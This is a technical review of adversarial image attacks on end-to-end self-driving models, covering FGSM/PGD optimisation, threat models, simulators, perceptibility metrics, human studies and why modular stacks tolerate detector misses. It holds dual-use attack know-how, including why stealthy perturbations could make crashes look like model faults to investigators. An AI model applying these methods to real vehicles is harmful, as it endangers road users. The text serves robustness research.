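# Adversarial attacks on end-to-end driving models and the trade-off between visibility and effect

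## How end-to-end driving models work and how an attack is computed

An end-to-end driving model is a learned system that can be trained as a whole. It takes in sensor data, mostly camera images, and outputs either a planned path or direct commands for steering and speed. An adversarial attack on such a model is a deliberate change to its input, called a perturbation, that makes it drive badly. The perturbation can be a faint pattern spread over every pixel of the image or black paint on the road. Larger perturbations usually do more harm but are easier to notice, so much of the research studies how much harm an attacker can do at a given level of visibility.

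The older way to build a self-driving car is the modular stack, in which engineers develop perception, prediction, planning and control separately and then connect them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), attributes the move away from this design to fragile connections between the modules. A perception module may be optimized for a detection score that has little to do with planning, and the planner may receive a late or incomplete summary of the camera data. End-to-end training instead trains the parts together for the final driving task. Many current end-to-end models still detect cars and draw maps internally, but those parts are trained to support planning.

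This kind of training traces an error in the output back through every layer to the weights that contributed to it. An attacker can carry the same calculation one step further, to the pixels of the input image.

### From camera image to path

The simplest form is direct steering regression, in which a network takes an image and outputs a steering value. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a nine-layer network at NVIDIA to do this from a single front camera. Its output was the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero on a straight road, negative for left turns and positive for right ones. Training adjusted the network to reduce the squared difference between this output and a human driver's steering at the same moment. The system, better known as PilotNet, steered a test car for about 98% of a typical trip in New Jersey, excluding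 lane changes and turns from one road to another.

Recordings of good drivers rarely show a car returning from the edge of its lane, so the NVIDIA team added images shifted and rotated away from the lane centre, and labelled each with the steering needed to bring the car back within two seconds. Many later models are also trained to recover in similar ways, and an attacker has to overcome that training.

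A camera image does not show which way the car should go at a junction, so Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, also gave the network a command, such as "turn right at the next intersection". Their model takes an image of 200 by 88 pixels and, where available, the current speed. In the branched version, the command selects one of several specialised output branches, each of which returns a steering angle and an acceleration.

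*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, a later-generation model made of jointly trained modules. UniAD first combines images from several cameras into a single map of features seen from above, called the bird's-eye view. One module uses this map to track other road users, a second marks lanes, dividers and crossings, a third forecasts how all road users will move, and a fourth predicts which patches of ground they will occupy. The modules pass information along as "queries", vectors of learned features that each represent a particular car or piece of road. One query represents the self-driving car itself. The planner combines this query with a command (left, right or straight on), then uses the bird's-eye view again to produce a series of future positions, or waypoints.

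UniAD then corrects the planned path using a step that is not part of training. A numerical optimiser keeps the path close to the planner's proposal while pushing it away from areas that the occupancy module predicts will be occupied. This helps protect against ordinary planning errors, but the occupancy forecast comes from the same camera images, so a perturbation that corrupts the forecast can also corrupt the correction.

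*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) combines cameras with lidar, which measures distances by laser. It stitches three camera views into one image of 704 by 160 pixels and puts the lidar points into a top-down grid that covers 32 by 32 metres. Two networks process the image and grid in parallel, and at several stages an attention mechanism (a learned rule for which features should influence which others) lets each network use features from the other. The model outputs four waypoints, which a conventional feedback controller converts into steering, throttle and brake. A camera attack leaves the lidar data unchanged, but whether this reduces the attack's effect depends on how much the model relies on the images.

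Other planners consider many paths. *MindDrive* (2025) divides this work into trajectory generation, which focuses on producing good candidates, and trajectory selection, which focuses on scoring them. VADv2, for example, replaces the continuous space of possible plans with a large fixed "vocabulary" of plans and learns a probability for each, according to *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Diffusion planners start from random noise and refine it into a path over several steps. DiffusionDrive shortens this process by starting near anchors, typical paths fixed in advance.

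Vision-language-action models, the newest family, pass images and text through a large model pretrained on both, and some explain their decisions in words. EMMA writes its plan as text, while Orion passes its internal features to a separate path decoder. *DriveFine* (2026) reports that recent models increasingly use a diffusion planner to produce the path. Guan and colleagues list a mismatch between explanation and action among the family's risks, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the path is sensible.

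The attack depends on the form of the model's output. A small change in the pixels produces a small change in a predicted steering angle. A planner that picks the top-scoring path can keep the same path while the scores change, then switch abruptly when another path scores highest.

### The attack as an optimisation

Write x for the camera image as a long list of pixel values, f for the model and δ for the perturbation. The attacker wants to solve

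maximise D( f(x + δ), f(x) ) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

D measures the distance between two outputs, for example in degrees of steering or metres between two paths. The perturbation budget ε limits how much any single pixel value can change, on a scale of 0 to 255 or as a fraction such as 8/255. This limit on the largest change, called an L∞ norm bound, is the usual choice, though there are other ways to measure the overall change. ε is easy to compute with but only approximates what a person would notice. Similarity measures such as SSIM and LPIPS are designed to approximate this more closely.

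By the standard definition, an attack on a classifier succeeds if the output differs from the correct label while the change to the image stays below ε (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*). Driving outputs are continuous, and almost any change to the image moves the steering slightly, so a paper on driving has to state how large a deviation counts as success. Two attacks with the same success rate may have used very different thresholds.

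The formula above describes an untargeted attack, in which any large deviation counts as success. A targeted attack minimises the distance between the model's output and one the attacker chooses, such as a left turn where the route goes right. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) use both kinds over a run of frames. One objective sums the absolute differences between the steering angles with and without the attack, so the direction doesn't matter. Another sums the signed angles, which pushes the car to one chosen side. Their "hijacking" attack is meant to steer the car along a whole target route.

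The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the quickest way to approximate a solution. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

δ = ε · sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y) )

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct output and J for the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the image through the model and compute the loss.
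2. Work backwards through the layers to get the gradient, which holds one number per pixel value and gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.
3. Keep only the sign of each number.
4. Raise each pixel value by ε where the sign is positive, lower it by ε where it is negative, and clip anything that falls outside 0 to 255.

For a targeted attack, the loss measures the distance to the chosen output, and the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it. The step can ignore the size of the gradient because, under a cap on the largest change, there is no reason to change any pixel value that has an effect by less than the full ε. In Goodfellow's experiments, one such step made one type of image classifier misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that, with this method, a larger ε raises both the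 success rate and the difference a human may see.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps where FGSM takes one big one. Zhang and colleagues trace it from FGSM through the Basic Iterative Method of Alexey Kurakin and colleagues to a refinement by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. In its common form it starts from a random point within the budget and then repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y) ) )

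where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls every pixel value back to within ε of the original and within 0 to 255. Suppose ε is 8, α is 2 and a pixel value starts out at 100. It may roam between 92 and 108. If it has reached 107 and the next step would take it to 109, the projection returns it to 108. After each step the attacker computes a fresh gradient, so PGD can follow the model's response as it bends.

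In attacks on driving models, the random start helps when the attacker measures success as squared distance from the model's own clean output. Both that distance and its gradient are zero at the unaltered image, so FGSM has no direction to move in. A small random change to the image fixes this, as does measuring the error against the human driver's recorded path instead.

Adversarial training defends a model by solving the attacker's problem during training. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, it searches for the worst perturbation of each training image within ε, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error on the perturbed image.

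### Why small changes add up

An invented example shows why a change of two grey levels might matter. An image the size of Codevilla's, 200 by 88 pixels in three colours, has 52,800 inputs. In this example, the steering angle depends linearly on these inputs, and each one shifts it by 0.0001° per grey level, some to the left and some to the right.

With ε = 2, the attacker changes every input by two levels in whichever direction pushes the steering to the right. The effects add up to 52,800 × 2 × 0.0001° ≈ 10.6°. If a coin flip decides the direction for each input instead, most of the effects cancel, and the steering change has a standard deviation of √52,800 × 0.0002°, or about 0.05°. Both perturbations change every input by exactly two levels, less than 1% of the scale. For random changes to reach 10.6° in a typical draw, they would have to be about 230 times larger, or some 460 grey levels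 on a scale that ends at 255. A model can therefore tolerate camera noise and still fail badly under an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

The gap widens with resolution because the effects of aligned changes grow with the number of inputs, while those of random changes grow only with the square root of that number. TransFuser's stitched image has 337,920 inputs, but each pixel of a larger image probably affects the output less, so TransFuser is not necessarily six times easier to attack.

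The factor of 230 assumes that all inputs have equal weight, but in a real model a lane edge may matter much more than a patch of sky. If wᵢ is the effect of input i per grey level, the aligned total is ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|, and the random spread is ε times the square root of the sum of the wᵢ². The ratio between the two is largest when the weights are equal, so 230 is the maximum for this image size.

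The models are also not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear", and FGSM follows from that idea. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that an image and its FGSM version do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that there is significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The sum in the example therefore does not reliably predict how a given ε would affect a real model. The non-linearity also explains why recomputing the gradient helps. The example relies only on the fact that many tiny effects can add up, which is still true.

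The 10.6° figure also applies to only one frame, which lasts a twentieth of a second at 20 frames per second. The car's later path depends on how long the attacker can sustain the attack, and on whether the steering errors compound or the model corrects them.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD need the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's weights. An attacker who has the whole model has white-box access, one who knows part of it has gray-box access, and one who knows none of its internals has black-box access.

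Papers do not use these words consistently. The "black-box" attacker of Zhang and colleagues lacks the target model's gradients but knows its architecture and computes the perturbation on another model of the same design. That is gray-box access under the definition here. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) assumes a more restricted attacker, who can neither look inside the target model nor send it test images. Results under the first condition are therefore weak evidence about the second.

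An attacker who has no access to the model's gradients but can query the model can estimate the gradient from its outputs. Changing one input at a time takes 52,800 queries for a single frame in the example above, or about half an hour at the 30 frames per second of NVIDIA's system. More efficient methods need fewer queries. Another approach is to search over fewer variables. Boloor and colleagues describe a painted line by a few numbers, such as its position and angle. They run the simulator with a candidate line, score the drive and use a statistical method to choose the next candidate. They could not simply follow a gradient, because the paint affects the steering only through the simulator.

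The attacker in Sahu and colleagues' work cannot query the model and so has to apply a ready-made distortion such as blur or rely on transfer, the use of a perturbation computed on one model against another. In the linear example, suppose the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model that agrees with the target on the direction of the effect for 60% of the inputs. The other 40% push the target the wrong way and cancel part of the effect, leaving a fifth of it, or 2.1° instead of 10.6°. That is still more than 40 times the random spread. At 50% agreement, the systematic effect disappears. Transfer can therefore succeed between models that are only loosely alike, but it usually weakens the attack, and restoring the lost strength requires a larger ε, which makes the perturbation more visible.

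### Where the models take their driving tests

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded frames, so its output does not affect the next input. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, and each action changes the next input.

The usual open-loop test of planning uses nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. A common score is the distance between the model's planned path and the one the human driver took. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but Guan and colleagues point out that they cannot measure how well a model recovers from its own mistakes, and that a model may score well by extrapolating from the car's current motion without using the images much. The tests can also overstate the effect of an attack that moves the end of the path two metres in one frame, if the car would have corrected it in the next, or understate the effect of a small steady bias that would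 eventually take the car into the opposite lane.

CARLA is a driving simulator with its own towns, traffic and weather, and it is the standard simulator for closed-loop tests. Sahu and colleagues run it in steps of 0.05 seconds, and it waits for the model's output at each step. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. Because the score combines very different failures into one number, a car that stops at the start and stays there scores about as badly as one that crashes repeatedly along the route. Bench2Drive is a newer closed-loop benchmark that runs in CARLA.

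NAVSIM falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It feeds the model recorded sensor data, then runs the planned path in a simple simulation where other road users don't react. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the score, which multiplies penalties for collisions and for leaving the drivable area by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. This score is a closer measure of safety than distance from a human path. NAVSIM is still an open-loop test under the definition here, because the plan never changes the images that follow.

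A closed loop needs new camera images for wherever the car ends up, and simulated images do not look quite real. As an early compromise, the NVIDIA team warped recorded video to show the road as it would have looked from the car's new position, and reset the car's position once it was more than a metre off centre. Geng and colleagues use a generative model to produce realistic camera images from simulated traffic.

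Their work also uses "adversarial" in a second sense. Their platform first runs the driving model, UniAD or VAD, through recorded traffic and stores its path. For a second run, it gives one nearby vehicle the trajectory that scores best on a mix of early collision, plausibility and smooth motion. The car's cameras then show a dangerous scene accurately, so a failure is evidence of how the model handles danger. In an image attack, the scene is safe, but the perturbation makes the model drive as if the scene were different. Other traffic has to move plausibly, whereas a perturbation has to stay small or unremarkable. A line painted on the road is physical but belongs with the image attacks, because it reaches the model as altered pixels and a human driver would drive over it.

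## How visibility is measured and who could notice

Because ε only approximates what a person would notice, papers on attacks also report other measures of visibility. Software computes all of these measures from the images alone, and their results can conflict with each other and with people's judgments.

### Norms and PSNR

A norm reduces the whole perturbation δ to one number. The general formula is

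‖δ‖ₚ = ( Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ )^(1/p).

For p = 2, the norm is ordinary straight-line distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √( Σᵢ δᵢ² ). As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit the norm equals the size of that change, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|. The bound ε usually applies to this L∞ norm. Some papers also use L0, which counts the changed pixels.

The image of 200 by 88 pixels from the earlier example has 52,800 values. If every value changes by 2 levels, the L∞ norm is 2 and the L2 norm is 2 × √52,800, or about 460. Changing every value by 40 levels in only 44 pixels, a square less than seven pixels wide, gives the same L2 norm, but a viewer would probably notice the square much sooner. The L∞ norm differs between these two cases, but it is the same whether one pixel changes by 2 levels or all of them do.

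PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts the L2 norm on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( 255² / MSE ), where MSE = ‖δ‖₂² / n

and n is the number of values. A higher PSNR means a closer match. When every value moves by 2 levels, the mean squared error (MSE) is 4 and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 4) = 42.1 dB. When every value moves by 8, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR falls to 30.1 dB. The square of 44 pixels also scores 42.1 dB, because PSNR contains no information that the L2 norm lacks.

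These measures compare each pixel only with the pixel at the same position. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that people can hardly see a slight rotation, yet it produces a large norm. A camera that shakes by one pixel would also produce large pixel differences at every sharp edge in the scene.

### SSIM, and why sky differs from asphalt

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For a window x and its altered version x′,

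SSIM = [ (2μμ′ + c₁)(2σₓₓ′ + c₂) ] / [ (μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂) ].

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ² and σ′² their variances, and σₓₓ′ their covariance, which is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually about 6.5 and 58.5, prevent division by numbers near zero.

In the invented cases below, every pixel value changes by exactly 8 levels, so L∞ is 8 and PSNR is 30.1 dB in every case. "Mixed" means half the values go up and half go down, in a fine pattern unrelated to the scene.

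| Window | Average brightness | Spread (σ) | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 200 | 1 | all up | 0.999 |
| Clear sky | 200 | 1 | mixed | 0.49 |
| Rough asphalt | 100 | 20 | mixed | 0.93 |
| Dark roadside | 10 | 1 | all up | 0.85 |

The mixed pattern stands out on clear sky because it is the only texture there. It is hard to see on asphalt, which already varies by more than 8 levels from pixel to pixel. Vision scientists call this masking. Brightening the whole sky slightly creates no pattern to see.

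The eye responds to relative changes in light, so the same change in pixel value can be easier to see in a night image. On a standard computer screen, going from level 10 to level 18 roughly doubles the light, while going from 200 to 208 adds about 9%. The change from 10 to 18 may be obvious in a dark room but invisible on a sunlit screen. Real night images also contain sensor noise, which can mask a fine pattern.

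SSIM handles these cases better than a norm does, but it can still miss important changes and penalize slight ones. It averages scores over windows of the image, which hides local damage. If an attacker erased a pedestrian who fills 1% of the frame, and SSIM fell to zero there, the whole image would still score 0.99. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports an SSIM of 0.95 between two portraits with different faces, but only 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly rotated and shifted copy.

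### LPIPS and FID

LPIPS passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the internal features layer by layer, position by position. It adds up the weighted squared differences, so a lower score means a closer match. The features respond to edges, textures and shapes, so the score is closer to human judgement than a pixel count is. However, the network may miss some visible differences, and an attacker who minimises LPIPS by gradient descent may end up with images that get low scores but look odd.

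The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images by summarising the features of each set as a mean and covariance, then measuring the distance between the summaries. It does not compare each attacked frame with its own original. Shuffling the frames of a drive, for example, would give an FID of zero, even though nearly every frame would be in the wrong place. A low FID can therefore show that attacked frames look like typical driving frames, but not that anyone would mistake one for its original.

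In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) use SSIM, LPIPS and FID to judge whether people would notice the perturbations. Such scores are useful to the extent that they predict what people report seeing.

### What people saw in experiments

Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked them to name the object or digit in small images. One group saw originals. Another saw adversarial images made to look like the originals, and a third saw images at about the same distance from the originals as the second group's, but made to mislead people as well as the model. If images a small distance apart always looked alike, the three groups would have done about equally well.

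| Norm | Size of change | Originals | Made to look alike | Made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4–5% of pixels | 95% correct | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 6, on a scale of 0 to 1 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | 0.1, about 25 of 255 levels | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the L2 and L∞ tests, the researchers made the last two groups of images with nearly the same algorithm, raising SSIM for one group and lowering it for the other. In the L∞ test, accuracy more than halved even though the norm stayed fixed. However, the images were at most 32 pixels wide, and the changes were about three times the 8/255 common in attack papers. The task was also to recognise the content, which people can often do in an image they know someone has altered.

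Several later studies reached the same conclusion about norms. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected human scores for adversarial images and concluded that norms do not track those scores. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty students and researchers picked the closest matches to pictures of traffic signs and everyday objects, and their ranking differed from the one given by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) extends the criticism to SSIM and to distances between network features, and reports that 27 of 32 papers surveyed used pixel norms, half of them because other papers had.

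*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for the budgets in common use. In the study, 330 people each viewed 50 bird photographs at 224 by 224 pixels and judged whether each one was perturbed. Every photograph appeared clean and at ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations, caught those of 4/255 more often than not and caught over 80% of those at 8/255. Four in five images were perturbed, so always answering "perturbed" would have caught them all, but the low detection rates at small ε suggest that few participants did this. Participants had seen examples and knew what to look for, so an unsuspecting viewer would probably notice less. Still, 8/255 is a poor default for an attack described as imperceptible.

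*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that recolour an image or regenerate it with a diffusion model, without limiting the change per pixel. The 346 participants each saw 50 real and 50 attacked images. They rated each image without the original beside it, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack counted as imperceptible if its average rating came within 0.2 of the average for real images, and all six failed. The best-rated attack, AdvPP, scored −0.52 against 0.59 for real images, but it fooled the image classifier only 8% of the time. Natural Color Fool fooled it 92% of the time and received the worst rating, −1.69 against 1.03 for real images.

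NCF came first in that study's combined ranking of eight automatic measures and had by far the best score on a measure closely related to FID. The target was a classifier hardened against small perturbations, which may have forced the attacks to make cruder changes than usual. That would explain why people gave low ratings, but not why the automatic measures ranked the attack that people found most obvious above the others.

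LPIPS is better supported. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between one version of LPIPS and how easily people noticed an attack. But Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 measures with human ratings image by image, and even the most consistent one rarely had a correlation above 0.3. The two results may be compatible, because the first comparison covers seven attacks at three strengths each. A measure can rank attacks well on average but still be poor at predicting which frames someone would notice.

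### Driving scenes, but no drivers

In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested images from the CARLA simulator in which attack patterns covered a car's paintwork. They recruited 126 people on a campus, with an average age of 22. Each person looked at an image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated how natural it looked on a five-point scale. Across 2,688 images, cars without an attack pattern averaged 3.93, and the most natural of the five attacks averaged 2.77. Distance, viewing angle and brightness affected the ratings, and the best conditions made attacks look up to 35% more natural. Attacks looked more natural from farther away, which matters for a driver who first sees the car at a distance.

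Li and colleagues also surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Of the 20 that described their attacks as natural or stealthy, 11 included no experiment to test that claim.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a survey of 121 people who were asked whether they saw a real sign of a given type in an image. The attack was meant to make software detect a sign that people would not accept as one. Of the participants, 21% took it for a normal sign, compared with 68% for an older attack that included the word "STOP".

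None of these studies tested whether drivers notice perturbed images. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) recruited 30 licensed drivers to watch videos, but they judged how realistically the surrounding cars moved in dangerous simulated traffic. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) used fixed rules to simulate a driver's reactions to an attack. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) asserts that drivers can often spot stickers or odd lighting on a sign and take over. That is plausible, but a driver at speed has other things to look at, whereas the campus participants in Li's study only had to judge the picture.

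### Attacks designed around human vision

Some attacks put large changes where people are likely to miss them, instead of making every change small. PerC-AL works in CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances are meant to look about equally different. It alternates between steps that increase the model's error and steps that reduce the colour distance from the original. A saturated red jacket may tolerate a larger numerical change than a grey wall before people notice, so the method can change the jacket more. But it has no fixed cap per pixel, so it may make large changes when a model is hard to fool. Zeng and colleagues measured an SSIM of only about 0.2 for PerC-AL on driving frames.

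NCF divides an image into regions and recolours each with colours that occur naturally in that kind of region, based on a large collection of labelled scenes. It can therefore choose from more colours for a wall than for a person's skin or the sky. The reasoning is sound, but in the ratings from Fazlija and colleagues, people often spotted strong colour casts in the images at once.

SSAH uses spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Broad shapes are low-frequency, while sharp edges and fine grain are high-frequency. People rely heavily on broad shapes, so SSAH concentrates its changes in the fine detail. Compression and resizing tend to remove fine detail, so they may weaken the attack before it reaches the model.

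Generative attacks convert the image into a compact code, change the code and decode it into a new image. The decoder has learned to produce realistic pictures, so the changes tend to appear as altered texture or slightly different objects instead of static. In *AdvGLOW*, Bai, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a reversible model of this kind on traffic scenes and report that both people and software have trouble detecting the results. However, limiting changes to the code does not set the same limit on changes to the pixels, so an ε of 0.03 on the code cannot be compared with 8/255 on the image, even though the two numbers are nearly equal. In Fazlija's study, one diffusion attack returned entirely new images that only vaguely resembled the originals, and another distorted written text. Either change could alter the meaning of a driving scene.

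### Flicker and the share of frames altered

The measures above apply to one frame at a time. An attack that computes a new perturbation for every frame can score well on each frame and still shimmer when the frames play as video. The average of |δₜ₊₁ − δₜ|, the change in the perturbation from one frame to the next, is a simple measure of this shimmer. If the perturbation shifts every pixel value by 2 levels, up or down at random in each frame, half the shifts change by 4 levels at the next frame and the other half stay the same, which gives an average of 2.

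People are most sensitive to flicker over a large area at about 10 cycles per second. A perturbation that reverses on every frame of a 20-frame-per-second video flickers at that rate. Fine-grained flicker is harder to see than flicker across the whole sky. A universal perturbation, which is the same in every frame, does not flicker, but it may look like dirt on the lens because it stays still while the scene moves.

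An attacker can also alter only some of the frames. If one frame in ten has an SSIM of 0.6 and the rest are untouched, the average over the drive is 0.96, even though the altered frames may flash visibly. A paper should therefore also report the SSIM of the worst frame and the share of frames altered. The share also affects whether a person checking recordings would see an altered frame. A random sample of 20 frames has an 88% chance of including at least one if 10% of frames are altered, and an 18% chance if 1% are. The person would still have to recognise it as altered.

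### Who would notice

An attack is easiest to detect for an engineer who has both the clean and the attacked recording, because subtracting one from the other reveals even a change of a single grey level. Comparing images by eye is much less reliable. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with machine-learning backgrounds compared clean and attacked images side by side. They identified the attacked image 94.5% of the time for an ordinary patch attack, but only 4.2% of the time for one designed to be invisible. Engineers usually have no clean copy, though, unless a device recorded the images before the attacker could alter them.

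A passenger sees the road through the windows, so they can't see a perturbation inside the camera feed at any ε, but they may notice the car drifting out of its lane. A passer-by can't see the feed either, but can see a painted line or a patch. An attack on the scene therefore has to be inconspicuous, though it need not be imperceptible, because people walk past odd markings on roads every day.

Monitoring software can detect changes that people would miss. If the camera signs each frame cryptographically, any change invalidates the signature, even a change of one grey level. Without a signature, the software has to judge the image itself. Fazlija and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model released in 2024. It gave negative ratings to about 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks, but only to 61% and 29% of those from the other two. It also failed to give a positive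 rating to about 4% of real photographs. At 20 frames per second, that would mean nearly one false alarm every second, and the checks would have cost about $119 per camera per hour at the prices of the time. Detectors trained for driving can be faster.

For most of a drive, an attack on the camera feed doesn't need to be visually imperceptible, because nobody normally watches the raw images from a moving car. An attacker who can rewrite those images could freeze the picture or show a different road, and keeping to a tight ε only makes the attack weaker. One exception is driverless taxi services, whose remote staff can look through a car's cameras when the car requests help.

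Researchers still have a reason to keep perturbations small, because a large change can alter the correct way to drive. If the attacker replaces the road with one that bends right, a model that turns right has driven correctly for the images it received. The turn is a mistake only if the correct way to drive has not changed. Plainly visible noise can meet that condition, so this reason does not justify requiring perturbations to be invisible.

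The best argument for imperceptibility is that someone may watch the recording later. If investigators saw a frozen or replaced picture after a crash, they would suspect tampering. If the road looked ordinary, they would suspect a fault in the driving model, and the attacker might still have access after the investigation. Redgrave and Czajka argue similarly about image models in general that people can learn from a failure they can explain, and that even an untrained person can usually see the cause when the perturbation size is 8/255.

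That benefit depends on how the investigators work. They could rerun the model on the recorded frames and on slightly smoothed copies, since, as Fazlija and colleagues note, such processing can remove small adversarial changes. A large difference between the two plans would be suspicious, even if every frame looked normal. If the recorder had compressed the video, however, the compression might already have removed the perturbation. The model would then drive correctly in the rerun, and the investigators could not reproduce the crash.

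## UniAD and the difference from attacks on separate perception modules

A perturbation can fool a car's object detector without changing how the car drives. Sahu and colleagues note that most attack studies target modular systems, usually through a single task such as detecting objects or lanes. An end-to-end model such as UniAD lets an attacker target the planned path itself. Whether this makes end-to-end models easier to attack depends partly on how many perception errors a modular system can tolerate before its driving changes.

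### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Suppose an attacker wants a car with a modular stack to run a stop sign. Making the detector miss the sign in a single frame is not enough, because a tracker between the detector and the planner keeps a list of nearby objects. The tracker adds an object once the detector has reported it in H consecutive frames and deletes it after R consecutive frames without a report. Baidu's Apollo driving system uses H = 4 and R = 6. The planner brakes for signs on the list, so the attacker has to keep the sign off the list until the car is too close to stop.

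If the detector misses the sign in 60% of frames, and each miss is independent, the chance that it misses six given frames in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Some trackers wait for 40 misses, and 0.6⁴⁰ is about one in 750 million. With a miss rate of 95%, the chance is 74% for six frames and 13% for 40. Inventing an object is easier in this respect because the detector has to report it only H times in a row, and the tracker then keeps tracking it through short gaps.

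Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how well published attacks work against a full driving system. They printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three earlier attacks and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often four well-known detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. A simulator randomly dropped detections to match those rates and passed the rest to a tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and conventional controllers.

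The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, and the most effective one did so in 71%, but none made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. They worked best when the sign was far away and looked small, and poorly at closer distances where the car still had time to brake. The car needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, and one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

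The 71% also overstates the attack's effect. It is the average miss rate over all nine distance ranges, and in five of them the detector, an old one called YOLO v2, never found the clean sign either. By the same measure, the detector misses an unaltered stop sign 66% of the time. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. Some of the apparent gap between fooling the detector and fooling the car therefore comes from misses that the attack didn't cause.

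The finding of zero violations is also uncertain, because the team ran each attack only ten times at each speed. Even if the true violation rate were 20%, ten runs would produce no violations about one time in nine. The overall result is stronger because there were no violations across all the attacks and speeds. The simulator also treated misses as independent, but real consecutive frames look alike, so misses probably come in clusters, which would help the attacker get past the tracker.

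The effect of an attack also depends on how hard the car brakes. Stopping from 35 mph takes about 20 metres at a deceleration of 6 m/s² and about 36 metres at 3.4 m/s². With the gentler braking, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs under Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% under those of Autoware, another driving system. With the harder braking, it caused none under either. In tests of an existing T-shirt pattern meant to hide a pedestrian, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs on average. A modular stack can therefore tolerate some perception errors, but how many depends on the object, the tracker and the braking.

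The same paper showed what happens when an attack takes the rest of the car into account. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A car that starts D₀ away and approaches at speed v, filming η frames per second, has recorded

F(s) = (η/v) · (D₀ − fL/s)

frames by the time the sign reaches size s. The derivative is ηfL/(vs²), so the number of frames at a given size falls with the square of that size. A sign 30 pixels wide fills about 11 times as many frames, per pixel of width, as one 100 pixels wide. Earlier attacks had optimised their patterns over all sizes equally. Wang, Luo and colleagues weighted the sizes by this formula and kept only the distances at which a detection could still affect braking.

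Violation rates rose by about 70 percentage points on average with both changes, compared with about 20 points for the weighting alone and about 28 for the choice of distances alone. The team describes patches on signs as very stealthy, but the experiments measure driving, not whether people notice the patches.

### What commercial cars did

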